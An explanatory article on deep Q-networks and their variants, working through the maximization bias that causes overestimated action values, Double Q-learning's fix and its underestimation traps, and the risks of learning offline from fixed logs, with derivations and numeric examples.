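# DQN, Double DQN and Dueling DQN: overestimated action values and learning from logged data

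## What a Q-network estimates, and what it means to learn off-policy

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each action available in a given situation. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns how to act from rewards rather than from labelled correct answers. Researchers at DeepMind introduced DQN in 2013 to play Atari video games from the screen image, and colleagues there soon published two modifications, Double DQN and Dueling DQN. All three learn from records of past behaviour, which may differ from the behaviour whose value the network estimates. All three also tend to rate some actions too highly. An agent that keeps acting will often encounter these errors and correct them, but an agent trained only on a fixed set of old records cannot, so its estimates can be badly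 wrong.

### States, rewards and returns

At each discrete step, the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$ from a fixed list, receives a number called the reward $r$, and arrives in a next state $s'$. In the Atari work, the state is the last four screen images, the actions are joystick and button positions, and the reward is the change in the game score. The record of one step, $(s, a, r, s')$, is called a transition. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state.

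The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 5, after which the game ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it is about 5.90. The choice of $\gamma$ matters more for distant rewards. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight at 0.99 and practically none at 0.9.

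The action value, or Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. Action values are useful for improving a policy because $a$ need not be an action that $\pi$ would choose, so they measure the expected return of deviating from $\pi$ for one step. The greedy policy for a set of estimated action values takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

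### The Bellman equation and the Q-learning update

Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after action $a$ in state $s$. These optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here $\bar r(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward for the action, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that it leads to state $s'$. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) explain the intuition in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first DQN paper. If the optimal values one step ahead were already known, the best action now would be the one with the largest sum of reward and discounted value.

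Nobody knows those values at the start. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, starts from arbitrary guesses and uses the equation as a correction rule. After each transition it moves one entry of a table part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The reward $r$ is observed, but the second term uses the learner's own current estimate at the next state. Building a target from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping. If $s'$ ends the episode, the target is $r$ alone. Code that omits this case credits the agent with rewards after the episode has ended.

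Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a small example. Three cells, S1, S2 and S3, lie in a column with an exit at each end. Leaving downwards from S3 gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The discount is 0.9, the step size is 1, and all entries in the table of action values start at zero. The first episode ends with the rewarded move, so the entry for "down" at S3 becomes 1 and the others stay at 0. In the second episode, the target for moving from S2 to S3 is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, the target for moving from S1 to S2 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value of the exit spreads backwards through the table because each entry is computed from the one after it, and an error at S3 would spread in the same way.

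### Why it does not matter who chose the action

The fourth episode of the same example shows what off-policy learning means. The agent moves down from S1 to S2 and then, exploring at random, goes back up. When it reaches S2, the table's values there are 0.9 for "down" and 0 for "up". Q-learning uses the larger value, so its target for the move from S1 is again 0.81, regardless of the agent's next step. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, would use the value of the action the agent actually took next. Its target would be 0.9 × 0 = 0, and with a step size of 1 it would erase the 0.81. Both targets are valid because the algorithms estimate different things. SARSA is on-policy because it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory moves. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of acting greedily from the next state onwards, whatever the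 agent does there.

The Q-learning update uses only $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$. Once the state and action are given, the environment alone determines the reward and next state, regardless of who chose the action or why. The update then estimates the value of $s'$ by taking the maximum over its action values in the table. The formula doesn't include the probability that the behaviour policy (the policy that chose the recorded actions) picked $a$. This is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) can list replay buffers, demonstrations and "any source of experience" as usable data, and why Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* adds logs from existing systems that never used reinforcement learning.

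That guide also says the target is computed under the optimal policy, which is a slight overstatement. The target uses the maximum over the current estimates, so it corresponds to the policy that is greedy with respect to those estimates, which may be badly wrong early in training.

The argument has two further limits. First, it assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If a doctor gave a drug because the patient looked pale, and the file doesn't mention the pallor, the record is misleading. Second, the behaviour policy still determines which state-action pairs the data contain, even though it drops out of the formula. The proof that tabular Q-learning converges to $Q^*$ requires suitably shrinking step sizes and infinitely many visits to every pair. Repeated passes over a finite log cannot meet the second requirement for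 a pair that the log doesn't contain.

### From a table to DQN

A table works for three cells, but an Atari game has too many possible screens to give each its own entry. DQN replaces the table with a neural network $Q(s,a;\theta)$, whose weights are $\theta$, so that experience in one state informs the estimates for similar states.

Combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data removes the guarantee of convergence and can drive the estimates to infinity. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. The standard demonstration, due to Leemon Baird, has only seven states, two actions, a linear function with eight weights, and a reward of zero everywhere. The correct values are all zero, and the function can represent them exactly. Yet the weights diverge when the behaviour policy takes one action six times out of seven and the policy under evaluation always takes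 the other. Much of DQN's design is intended to prevent this divergence in practice.

The network takes the state as input and outputs a separate value for each action. The 2013 experiments had between 4 and 18 actions. Some earlier designs took the state and one action as input, so they needed a separate pass through the network for every action they compared. With one output per action, a single pass gives all the values needed to find the maximum. During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest output, but with probability $\epsilon$ it takes a random one.

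DQN adds every transition to a large replay buffer, and each training step draws a small random batch from it. Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for this. The network can learn from a transition more than once, random draws break up the strong correlation between consecutive frames, and the training data no longer shift sharply whenever the policy changes. Without the buffer, if the policy came to favor moving left, the network would soon be training almost entirely on data from the left side of the screen. Most of the stored transitions come from older versions of the policy, so learning from them requires an off-policy update. The buffer also seems to have been essential, at least for DQN. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance fell severely when the developers switched it off.

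**The target network.** If the same weights produce both the prediction and the target, every update shifts the target too. DQN therefore keeps an older copy of the weights, $\theta^-$, and computes targets from that:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

The online network is the one being trained. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm copies the online network's weights into the target network, which stays frozen until the next copy.

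Training reduces the squared difference $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$ by gradient descent, treating $y$ as a constant. Many implementations instead use the Huber loss, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$ when $\delta = y - Q(s,a;\theta)$ is between −1 and 1, and $|\delta| - \tfrac{1}{2}$ otherwise. The gradient with respect to $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is then no larger for a difference of 10 than for a difference of 1.

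### The Atari settings

The algorithm reached this form in two stages. In the 2013 paper, it beat earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. That paper's pseudocode has the buffer but no separate target network. The version usually called "DQN" appeared in *Nature* on 26 February 2015, in Mnih and colleagues' *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) reran that version under its original conditions and listed the settings in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*.

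| | 2013 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 7 | 49 |
| Training | 10 million frames | 50 million steps (200 million frames) |
| Replay buffer | latest 1 million frames | latest 1 million transitions |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 |
| Target network | none in the pseudocode | copied every 10,000 steps |
| Rewards in training | every gain +1, every loss −1 | clipped to between −1 and 1 |
| Random actions ($\epsilon$) | from 100% down to 10% | from 100% down to 10% |

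The 2015 DQN used a discount factor of 0.99. One agent step spans four frames, and van Hasselt and colleagues give the interval between target-network copies in steps in one place and in frames in another. Anyone reproducing the work should first determine which unit is correct. The network trains on one batch of 32 for every four new transitions, so each transition is used about eight times on average before it leaves the buffer.

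Clipping the rewards lets the same learning rate work for games with very different scores. It also means that the network estimates returns in clipped reward rather than game points, and a bonus of 1,000 counts the same as a bonus of 10. Published results are based on real points, usually converted to a human-normalized score on which random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. A network's value estimates are therefore on a different scale from its published score, and checking whether they are too high requires comparing them with returns computed from clipped rewards.

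The maximum reward and the discount let us detect some overestimates without running the policy. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount is 0.99, no return can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100, so any output above 100 is an overestimate.

### What a single transition trains

Suppose a state has three possible actions, A, B and C, and the recorded action is B, with a reward of 1. The target network's outputs at the next state are 2, 5 and 3, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. The online network's outputs at the present state are 4 for A, 5 for B and 7 for C. The loss compares 5.95 with the 5 for B, and the gradient step raises that output. The outputs for A and C do not enter the loss. They may still change, because all three outputs share most of the network's weights, but this transition gives no evidence about whether 4 and 7 are accurate.

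The 7 for C still affects training. Some other transition will probably have this state as its next state, and its target will use the maximum of the three outputs. Once the target network has a copy of these weights, that maximum is the 7, so the network will learn that the earlier action leads to a valuable state. Each transition therefore tests one output, but its target relies on the largest of several outputs for the next state, which the data may never have tested.

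The two variants leave this asymmetry in place. Double DQN, proposed by van Hasselt and colleagues, changes how the target is computed. The online network chooses the next action and the target network supplies its value, which reduces the upward error that comes from taking the largest of several noisy estimates. Dueling DQN, introduced by Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, splits the network into two streams of layers. One estimates the value of the state, the other estimates how much better or worse each action is, and the network combines them into the usual one output per action. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes extensions of DQN, including the Double DQN target, as standard components of modern value-based agents.

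### A replay buffer and a log

"Off-policy" covers two situations that differ a good deal in practice. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish them by whether data collection continues. In ordinary DQN, each new version of the policy keeps collecting data, and its transitions join those of earlier versions in the buffer. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed dataset, collected under a behaviour policy that may be unknown. Treatment histories of hospital patients are a typical case, since few clinicians would let a partly trained policy try out treatments on patients.

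DQN needs only a small code change to learn offline. Levine and colleagues write Q-learning as a loop that alternates between collecting transitions and taking gradient steps. Loading the log into the buffer and setting the number of newly collected transitions to zero makes DQN an offline algorithm. Levine and colleagues add that not all methods that can run offline work well that way.

The estimate of 7 for action C suggests why. Suppose C really leads to a return of 2. An agent that is still interacting with the environment will choose C in that state because it has the highest estimate. The result enters the replay buffer, and training on it lowers the estimate. If the agent learns only from a log, and the log has no example of C in such a state, no transition will train that output directly, and the targets for earlier states will continue to use the 7.

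The Atari agents were also only mildly off-policy. Once $\epsilon$ had fallen to 10%, at least nine in ten of the actions entering the buffer had the network's highest estimated value at the time, and the buffer covered only the latest fiftieth of the full training run. Logged decisions by doctors or an older control system can differ much more from the policy the network learns, and the Q-learning update doesn't measure that difference.

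## Why taking the maximum overestimates, and by how much

The target for a transition contains the largest of the network's estimates at the next state. Even if each estimate is right on average, the largest tends to be too high. For example, suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The maximum is +1 in three of the four equally likely cases, and −1 only when both errors are negative. The average maximum is therefore (3 × 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, although the true maximum is 0 and neither estimate is biased.

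Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, derive the general statement from Jensen's inequality. For any set of noisy estimates $Q(s',a')$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right] \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

Q-learning needs the right-hand side but can only compute samples of the left-hand side. The difference between the two is the maximization bias.

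### The bias of a single target

In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) calculated the bias for a simple case where the next state has $m$ actions with the same true value, and the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between $-e$ and $e$.

Write each error as $2eu - e$, where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of the $m$ values of $u$ is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $x^m$. The density of the largest is then $m x^{m-1}$, and its mean is

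$$\int_0^1 x \cdot m x^{m-1}\, dx = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

Converting back to errors gives the expected excess of the maximum:

$$2e\,\frac{m}{m+1} - e = e\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

The target multiplies the maximum by the discount, so the bias of one target is $\gamma e (m-1)/(m+1)$. The table gives the excess before discounting, and also gives it for normally distributed errors.

| Equally good actions | Uniform errors between −e and e | Normal errors with standard deviation 1 |
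|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33e | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.60e | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.82e | 1.54 |
| 18 | 0.89e | 1.82 |

The last row matches the largest set of actions in the first Atari experiments. The columns use different units, but they can be compared because a uniform error between $-e$ and $e$ has a standard deviation of about 0.58e. For 4 actions, the excess is almost the same, at 1.04 standard deviations for uniform errors and 1.03 for normal errors. For 18 actions, it is 1.55 for uniform errors and 1.82 for normal errors. The difference arises because uniform errors can never exceed $e$, whereas the expected maximum of normal errors grows without limit as actions are added.

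The overestimate is bounded even if only the standard deviation of the errors is known, not their distribution. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, cites a bound that reduces to $\sigma\sqrt{m-1}$ when all $m$ unbiased estimates have standard deviation $\sigma$. This is 1.7σ for 4 actions and 4.1σ for 18, well above the figures for normally distributed errors.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, observed that the overestimate grew with the number of actions in a one-state problem where every action gives a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning's highest action value was above the correct value of 0 in every case, and it was largest with 80 actions and smallest with 20. Part of that increase is probably because each estimate is based on fewer rewards when there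 are 80 actions.

### A lower bound for any set of errors

These figures are averages over random errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a result about a single set of estimates, whatever produced the errors and whether or not they are independent. Suppose all $m$ actions in a state are truly worth $V$, the errors add up to zero, and the mean squared error is $C > 0$. Then

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\ge\; V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

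With five actions and $C = 1$, the maximum must be at least 0.5 too high. Errors of +0.5 on four actions and −2 on the fifth reach this limit exactly. They add up to zero, and their squares add up to 4 × 0.25 + 4 = 5, so their mean square is 1.

Let $b = \sqrt{C/(m-1)}$ be the minimum overestimate given by the bound, and suppose every positive error is smaller than $b$. If there are $n$ positive errors, their sum is less than $nb$. Because all the errors sum to zero, the negative errors also total less than $nb$ in size, so their squares sum to less than $n^2b^2$. The sum of all the squared errors is therefore less than $nb^2 + n^2b^2 = n(n+1)b^2$. At least one error is negative, so $n$ is at most $m-1$, and the sum is less than $m(m-1)b^2 = mC$. This contradicts the mean squared error being $C$, which requires the sum to equal $mC$, so at least one error must be $b$ or larger.

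The bound falls as $m$ rises, even though the bias in the table grows. The bound describes the most favorable arrangement of errors, in which one estimate is far too low and all the others are slightly too high to balance it. With 18 actions and $C = 1$, this means one error of −4.12 and seventeen of +0.24. With more actions, each positive error can be smaller. Random errors rarely fall into that pattern, and each additional action adds another chance of a large positive error.

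The condition that the errors add up to zero also matters, because if a network rates every action too low, the maximum can be too low.

### When the maximum is unbiased

So far the actions have been equally good. If one is clearly better, an error on another action counts only to the extent that it exceeds the difference between them. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, uses this identity:

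$$\max_a Q(s,a) - V^*(s) = \max_a \left[\,\text{error}(s,a) - \text{gap}(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the true value of the best action, and an action's gap is how far its true value falls below that. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and no error is larger than 0.3 in magnitude. On the right-hand side, the better action's term is at least −0.3 and the worse action's is at most 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. The maximum therefore always comes from the better action, whose error averages zero, so there is no bias.

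Errors that all actions share also leave the maximum unbiased if they average to zero. Suppose a network is equally likely to rate every action in a state 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low. The maximum is then off by the same 0.3 in either direction, and the errors cancel on average. A theorem in van Hasselt's 2013 paper covers both situations. The maximum of unbiased estimates is never too low on average, and it is right on average only if every truly best action always has the highest estimate.

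A trained DQN presumably lies between these extremes. Its outputs share most of the network's weights, so some of their error is common to all actions. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledge that approximation errors are generally not independent, and that the effect on the overestimation is hard to analyze. They also expect the bias to be near its maximum in navigation, where several moves often lead to about equally good places, and smaller in board games, where there are usually few good moves.

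The bias shrinks gradually as the true values move apart, and disappears once the gap is too large for errors to change which option looks best. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options whose estimates have normal errors with standard deviation 1. If the options are equally good, the estimate of the chosen one exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. If the true values are 1 apart, the average excess is 0.54, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. The excess falls to 0.21 when they are 2 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for values 1 apart because of a mistake in the simulation.

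Smith and Winkler compare the estimate with the true value of the chosen option, whereas the lemma compares it with the true value of the best option. If two actions are worth 5 and 4 and their estimates are 5 and 6, the maximum estimate is 1 above the best true value but 2 above the true value of the chosen action. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) takes the same approach as Smith and Winkler, defining overestimation as an estimate above the true value of the greedy policy. That policy can't do better than the optimal one, so overestimation measured this way is at least as large as when it is measured against the optimal policy's value.

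Van Hasselt cites proofs that no estimator of the highest mean is unbiased for every set of true means, even when the samples are normally distributed. A remedy such as Double Q-learning, the method on which Double DQN is based, changes the size and sometimes the sign of the bias but cannot remove it in every case.

### Errors without noise

Random rewards are only one source of error. Van Hasselt and colleagues built a demonstration showing that overestimation can occur even without noisy outcomes. The Atari games in the DQN experiments were deterministic, so DQN would have largely avoided overestimation if noisy outcomes were necessary.

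The state $s$ is a number between −6 and 6, and each state has ten actions with the same true value, which is $\sin(s)$ in one version and $2\exp(-s^2)$ in two others. For each action, the researchers fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at whole-number states, leaving out a different pair of neighboring states each time. The procedure involves no randomness, but the ten curves differ because each fit omits different states. The maximum of the ten estimates is above the true value at almost every state.

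The versions also differ in how flexible the fitted curve is. A polynomial of degree 6 could not match all the points it was fitted to. One of degree 9 could, but it strayed further from the true values between those points, and the overestimates grew. Greater flexibility made overestimation worse when there were gaps in the data, so enlarging a network is not an obvious fix. Thrun and Schwartz had attributed the problem to approximators with limited memory, whose error never quite disappears, and expected it to fade for methods that can store every example. That may hold with unlimited data.

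The ten polynomials are fitted separately, whereas a network that computes all its outputs from shared layers may have errors that are more similar across outputs. The demonstration shows that sparse data alone can cause the bias, but not how large the bias will be in DQN.

### How slowly more data removes it

When the errors do come from random rewards, averaging more of them reduces the bias, though slowly. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, proved a lower bound for a small problem. In the start state the action "left" leads, without a reward, to a second state with $k$ actions. Each of these pays a normally distributed reward with the same mean and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the episode ends. The learner keeps a table, starts from zeros, and uses step sizes that make each entry the average of its targets so far. After $Nk$ episodes, which is $N$ per action, the estimate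 for "left" is too high on average by at least

$$\frac{\gamma\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi \ln 2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{N}}$$

For four actions, $\sigma = 1$ and a discount of 0.99, the bound is about 0.079 after 400 episodes and 0.040 after 1,600. Halving it takes four times as much data. The proof requires the agent to explore reasonably evenly, so it doesn't cover, for example, cases where the agent has tried two actions more than $N$ times each.

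Q-learning overestimates by more than the bound because its estimate for "left" averages all the targets since the first episode, including those from when it had tried each action only once or twice. The bound is for a more favorable procedure that tries every action $N$ times before computing a single target.

The result applies to action values stored in a table, and Döring and colleagues do not include approximation error. In a neural network, approximation error might not shrink at the same rate, or at all.

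### How bootstrapping accumulates the bias

A bias of a few hundredths sounds harmless, but a target built on a biased estimate inherits its error and adds a new one. Suppose every state offers four equally good actions and the errors lie within 0.1. The maximum is then $b = 0.06$ too high on average. If the values at the next state already carry a bias $B$, the new target has a bias of $\gamma(B + b)$. Repeated backups bring this to the level at which it no longer changes:

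$$B = \gamma(B + b) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad B = \frac{\gamma b}{1 - \gamma}$$

At a discount of 0.99, the bias approaches a limit of 0.99 × 0.06 / 0.01 = 5.94, which is a hundred times the bias of the first target. The bias is about 0.57 after 10 backups and 3.8 after 100. At a discount of 0.9, the limit is 0.54.

This is a worst case because it assumes that all actions are equally good in every state and that every backup adds fresh errors of the same size. In a state with one clearly best action, the maximum adds no bias, but bias inherited from later states still passes through, reduced only by the discount.

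Omura and colleagues isolated the effect in a small experiment. They stored the values in a table, so there was no approximation error, and added normal noise with mean zero whenever they computed a target. The values settled above the optimal ones when the target used the maximum, but the noise had little effect when the target used an average over the current policy's actions, as in SARSA.

Negative errors don't accumulate in the same way. The maximum at a state is never below the estimate for the truly best action, however low the other estimates are, but one sufficiently overrated action can raise it. Lee used this asymmetry to derive separate bounds on positive and negative errors for tabular Q-learning with a constant step size, and the bound on positive errors can shrink more slowly. These are upper bounds, so an individual run may not show the difference, but it appeared in examples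 that Lee constructed and in an average of ten runs on a standard textbook problem.

### When overestimation changes the policy

Adding the same amount to every action's estimated value doesn't change which action the greedy policy takes. If two actions are worth 5 and 4 and the estimates are 7 and 6, the policy still takes the first. If the estimates are 5.5 and 6, it takes the second, which is worth 1 less. The harm depends on how much the error differs between actions available in the same state. Van Hasselt and colleagues give Pong as an example of harmless overestimation. DQN slightly overestimated its values there but still played almost perfectly, with an average score of 18.9 out of a possible 21.

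Overestimation probably differs between actions in most cases, because the bias an action accumulates depends on the states that follow it. The target for an action that ends the episode is just the reward, so it picks up no bias, while an action that leads into a long stretch of similar choices picks up a good deal. Differences in reward noise also make the bias uneven. Döring and colleagues describe a start state with two exits, one leading to rewards that are good on average and the other to rewards that are worse on average but vary much more. Q-learning can prefer the second exit for a long time.

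Thrun and Schwartz worked out how this can turn a policy away from its goal. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, and every target on the way carries the same excess $c$ before discounting. The correct values fall with distance from the goal, which leads the agent towards it. The estimate for the last step is 1, and the estimate for the step before it is $\gamma(1 + c)$. If $\gamma$ is greater than $1/(1+c)$, the earlier step has the higher estimate. With $c = 0.06$, this happens at any $\gamma$ above 0.943. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimates rise from 1 next to the goal towards 5.94 far from it, so they no longer lead the agent to the goal.

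A single bad target can be enough on a long path. If only the first value is too high and all the later ones are correct, a path of 60 steps with five actions per state still requires errors smaller than 0.0094, at any discount factor.

Thrun and Schwartz then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The robot could choose among five movements, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for a collision. With the most successful of their approximators, learning failed completely at a discount of 0.98. With one of the weaker ones, the estimates were often more than 10 too high, although no return could exceed 1. These results fit the theory, but a high discount may also make learning harder for other reasons. DQN later learned many Atari games at a discount of 0.99, so the worst case is not typical.

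Overestimation differs from deliberate optimism, an exploration technique in which the agent adds a bonus to the values of actions it has rarely tried. That bonus shrinks as the agent learns more about those actions. The maximization bias arises only through updates, and it is not systematically larger for the actions the agent most needs to learn about. Van Hasselt and colleagues call it "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty".

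Overestimation can nevertheless help by accident. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, tested a problem whose start state has two actions. "Right" ends the episode with a reward of 0. "Left" leads to a state with eight actions, each of which pays a fixed mean plus noise between −1 and 1. If the mean is −0.1, "right" is correct. But after one try of each of the eight actions, the highest estimate averages 7/9 − 0.1, or about 0.68, so "left" looks much better. If the agent averaged its rewards and tried the eight actions equally often, it would need nearly 70 tries of each before the expected maximum fell below zero.

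In this case, all the methods that Lan and colleagues compared eventually found the best policy. Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate, found it fastest. When they changed the mean to +0.1, being drawn to the noisy state became an advantage. Q-learning found the best policy first, while Double Q-learning settled on a worse one.

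## Double DQN: one network chooses the action, another values it

Q-learning overestimates action values because it uses the same estimates to choose the next action and to value it. Double Q-learning and Double DQN use one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. In the earlier example of two actions worth 0, with errors of +1 or −1, the maximum averaged 0.5. If a second, independent set of estimates values the chosen action, that value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages 0.

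### Two tables trained on different transitions

The method goes back to 2010, when van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed that the learner keep two tables of action values, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. After each transition the learner picks one table at random and updates only that one. If it picks $Q_1$, it finds the action with the highest value in $Q_1$ at the next state,

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')$$

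and moves its entry for $(s,a)$ part of the way towards a target that takes the value of that action from the other table:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_2(s',a^*)$$

When the algorithm picks $Q_2$ to update, the tables swap roles. Because each transition trains only one table, a run of lucky rewards that raises an action's value in $Q_1$ does not directly change that action's value in $Q_2$. The agent acts on the average of the two tables, so its behavior draws on all the data, and van Hasselt argues that the method is no less data-efficient than Q-learning. Each table still learns from only about half of the transitions, so its entries are noisier than a single table's would be.

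Van Hasselt proved that the bias of such an estimate is zero or negative if the values in $Q_2$ are right on average and independent of the choice made with $Q_1$. Whichever action $Q_1$ picks, its value in $Q_2$ then averages to its true value, which cannot exceed that of the best action. The estimate is therefore too low on average if $Q_1$ sometimes picks an inferior action, and right on average if it never does. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 0 and $Q_1$ picks the worse one a quarter of the time, the estimate averages 0.75 instead of 1. If all the actions are equally good, the bias is zero, whereas ordinary Q-learning has its largest bias in this case.

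The proof covers averages of independent samples, but in Double Q-learning each table's targets use values from the other, so the tables' errors may not stay independent. Van Hasselt proved separately that both tables converge to the optimal values under much the same conditions as Q-learning, including that every entry in each table is updated infinitely often.

His first experiment was a game of roulette with 170 possible bets and the option to walk away, which is worth 0. Nearly all the bets lose about 5 cents per dollar on average. The discount was 0.95, and every action was updated in every round. After 100,000 rounds, Q-learning with a step size of one over the number of updates estimated the value of every bet at between \$22.63 and \$22.67. A step size that shrinks more slowly reduced this to about \$9.60. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster and showed no significant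 underestimation, as the theory predicts when the bets are almost equally bad.

The second experiment was a small grid in which every move gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability and the final action at the goal gave +5. The best policy takes five actions, and the starting state is worth about 0.36. Over 10,000 steps, Double Q-learning received much better average rewards than Q-learning, but its estimate for the starting state was not much closer to 0.36. Estimates can therefore rank actions better without being much more accurate.

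The approach also works when the errors don't come from random rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested it on their ten fitted polynomials, where nothing is random. They chose the action with one set of curves and valued it with another set fitted to different states. On average, the resulting estimates were much closer to the true values than the maximum was.

### How underestimation can trap the learner

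A negative bias can prevent a learner from finding the best policy. In *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) analyzed a problem with two states and a discount factor of 0.99. In state $s_1$, every action gives a reward of 1 and leads back to $s_1$, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. In state $s_0$, the agent can stay and receive 1.1, or move to $s_1$ and receive 1. Staying forever is worth 110, and moving is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. In their model, every update adds an error between −1 and 1 to each estimate, and the estimates used to choose the action have separate errors from those used to value it. The true values of staying and moving differ by 10, much more than any of these errors, so the right action should be easy to find.

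It is easy if the estimate for $s_0$ is already near 110. But suppose that it is 100.162. The target for staying is then 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162 = 100.26, only 0.26 above the target for moving. With errors of up to 1 on each, staying has the higher estimate just 62.2% of the time. The new value of $s_0$ is on average

$$0.622 \times 100.26 + 0.378 \times 100 = 100.16$$

which is where it began. Ren and colleagues call such a value an approximate fixed point. They found another at 101.159, where the learner picks staying 92.9% of the time, as well as the correct one at 110.

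Only some of these fixed points attract the estimate. Under the same average update, an estimate above 101.159 tends to rise towards 110, because a higher estimate makes it easier to recognize staying as the better action. An estimate below 101.159 tends to return to 100.162, so a learner that starts there needs a run of lucky errors to get above 101.159. Ren and colleagues simulated this with a table of action values, normally distributed errors and a step size of 0.01. After 200,000 iterations, nearly a third of 1,000 runs had not found the best policy.

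They also proved that every fixed point in this model is the true value of some policy, possibly one that picks its actions partly at random. For example, the estimate of 100.162 is accurate for an agent that stays in $s_0$ 62.2% of the time, though it underestimates the best achievable value. Ordinary Q-learning does not meet the condition they used to show that extra fixed points can exist, and they leave open whether it can have several too.

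The proposed remedy is a lower limit on the targets, calculated from the collected data with a table of simplified states. In the two-state problem, a limit of 100.5 was enough to get the learner unstuck. The same remedy improved on Double DQN in a set of Atari games, which is some evidence that underestimation matters there. However, it also made the targets less variable, which may explain the improvement instead. The analysis also assumes that the two sets of errors are independent, which is far from true of Double DQN.

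### The Double DQN target

Double Q-learning trains two sets of values. Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted most of its benefit with the smallest possible change to DQN, which trains only one network but already keeps an older copy of it as the target network. They let the online network choose the next action and the target network value it. Written in the same form, the two targets are

$$y_{\text{DQN}} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-);\, \theta^-\big)$$

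$$y_{\text{Double}} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

Double DQN's target differs from DQN's only in using $\theta$ instead of $\theta^-$ inside the argmax. This requires one more pass of the online network over the next states in the batch. The replay buffer, the loss and the periodic copying of $\theta$ into $\theta^-$ stay the same, and the target for a transition that ends the episode is still the reward alone.

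Suppose that the reward is 0, the discount is 0.99, and the networks give these values at the next state:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online network | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Target network | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

DQN takes the largest number in the bottom row, so its target is 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287. Double DQN chooses B, the action with the online network's highest value, and uses the target network's value for B, which is 0.8, so its target is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792.

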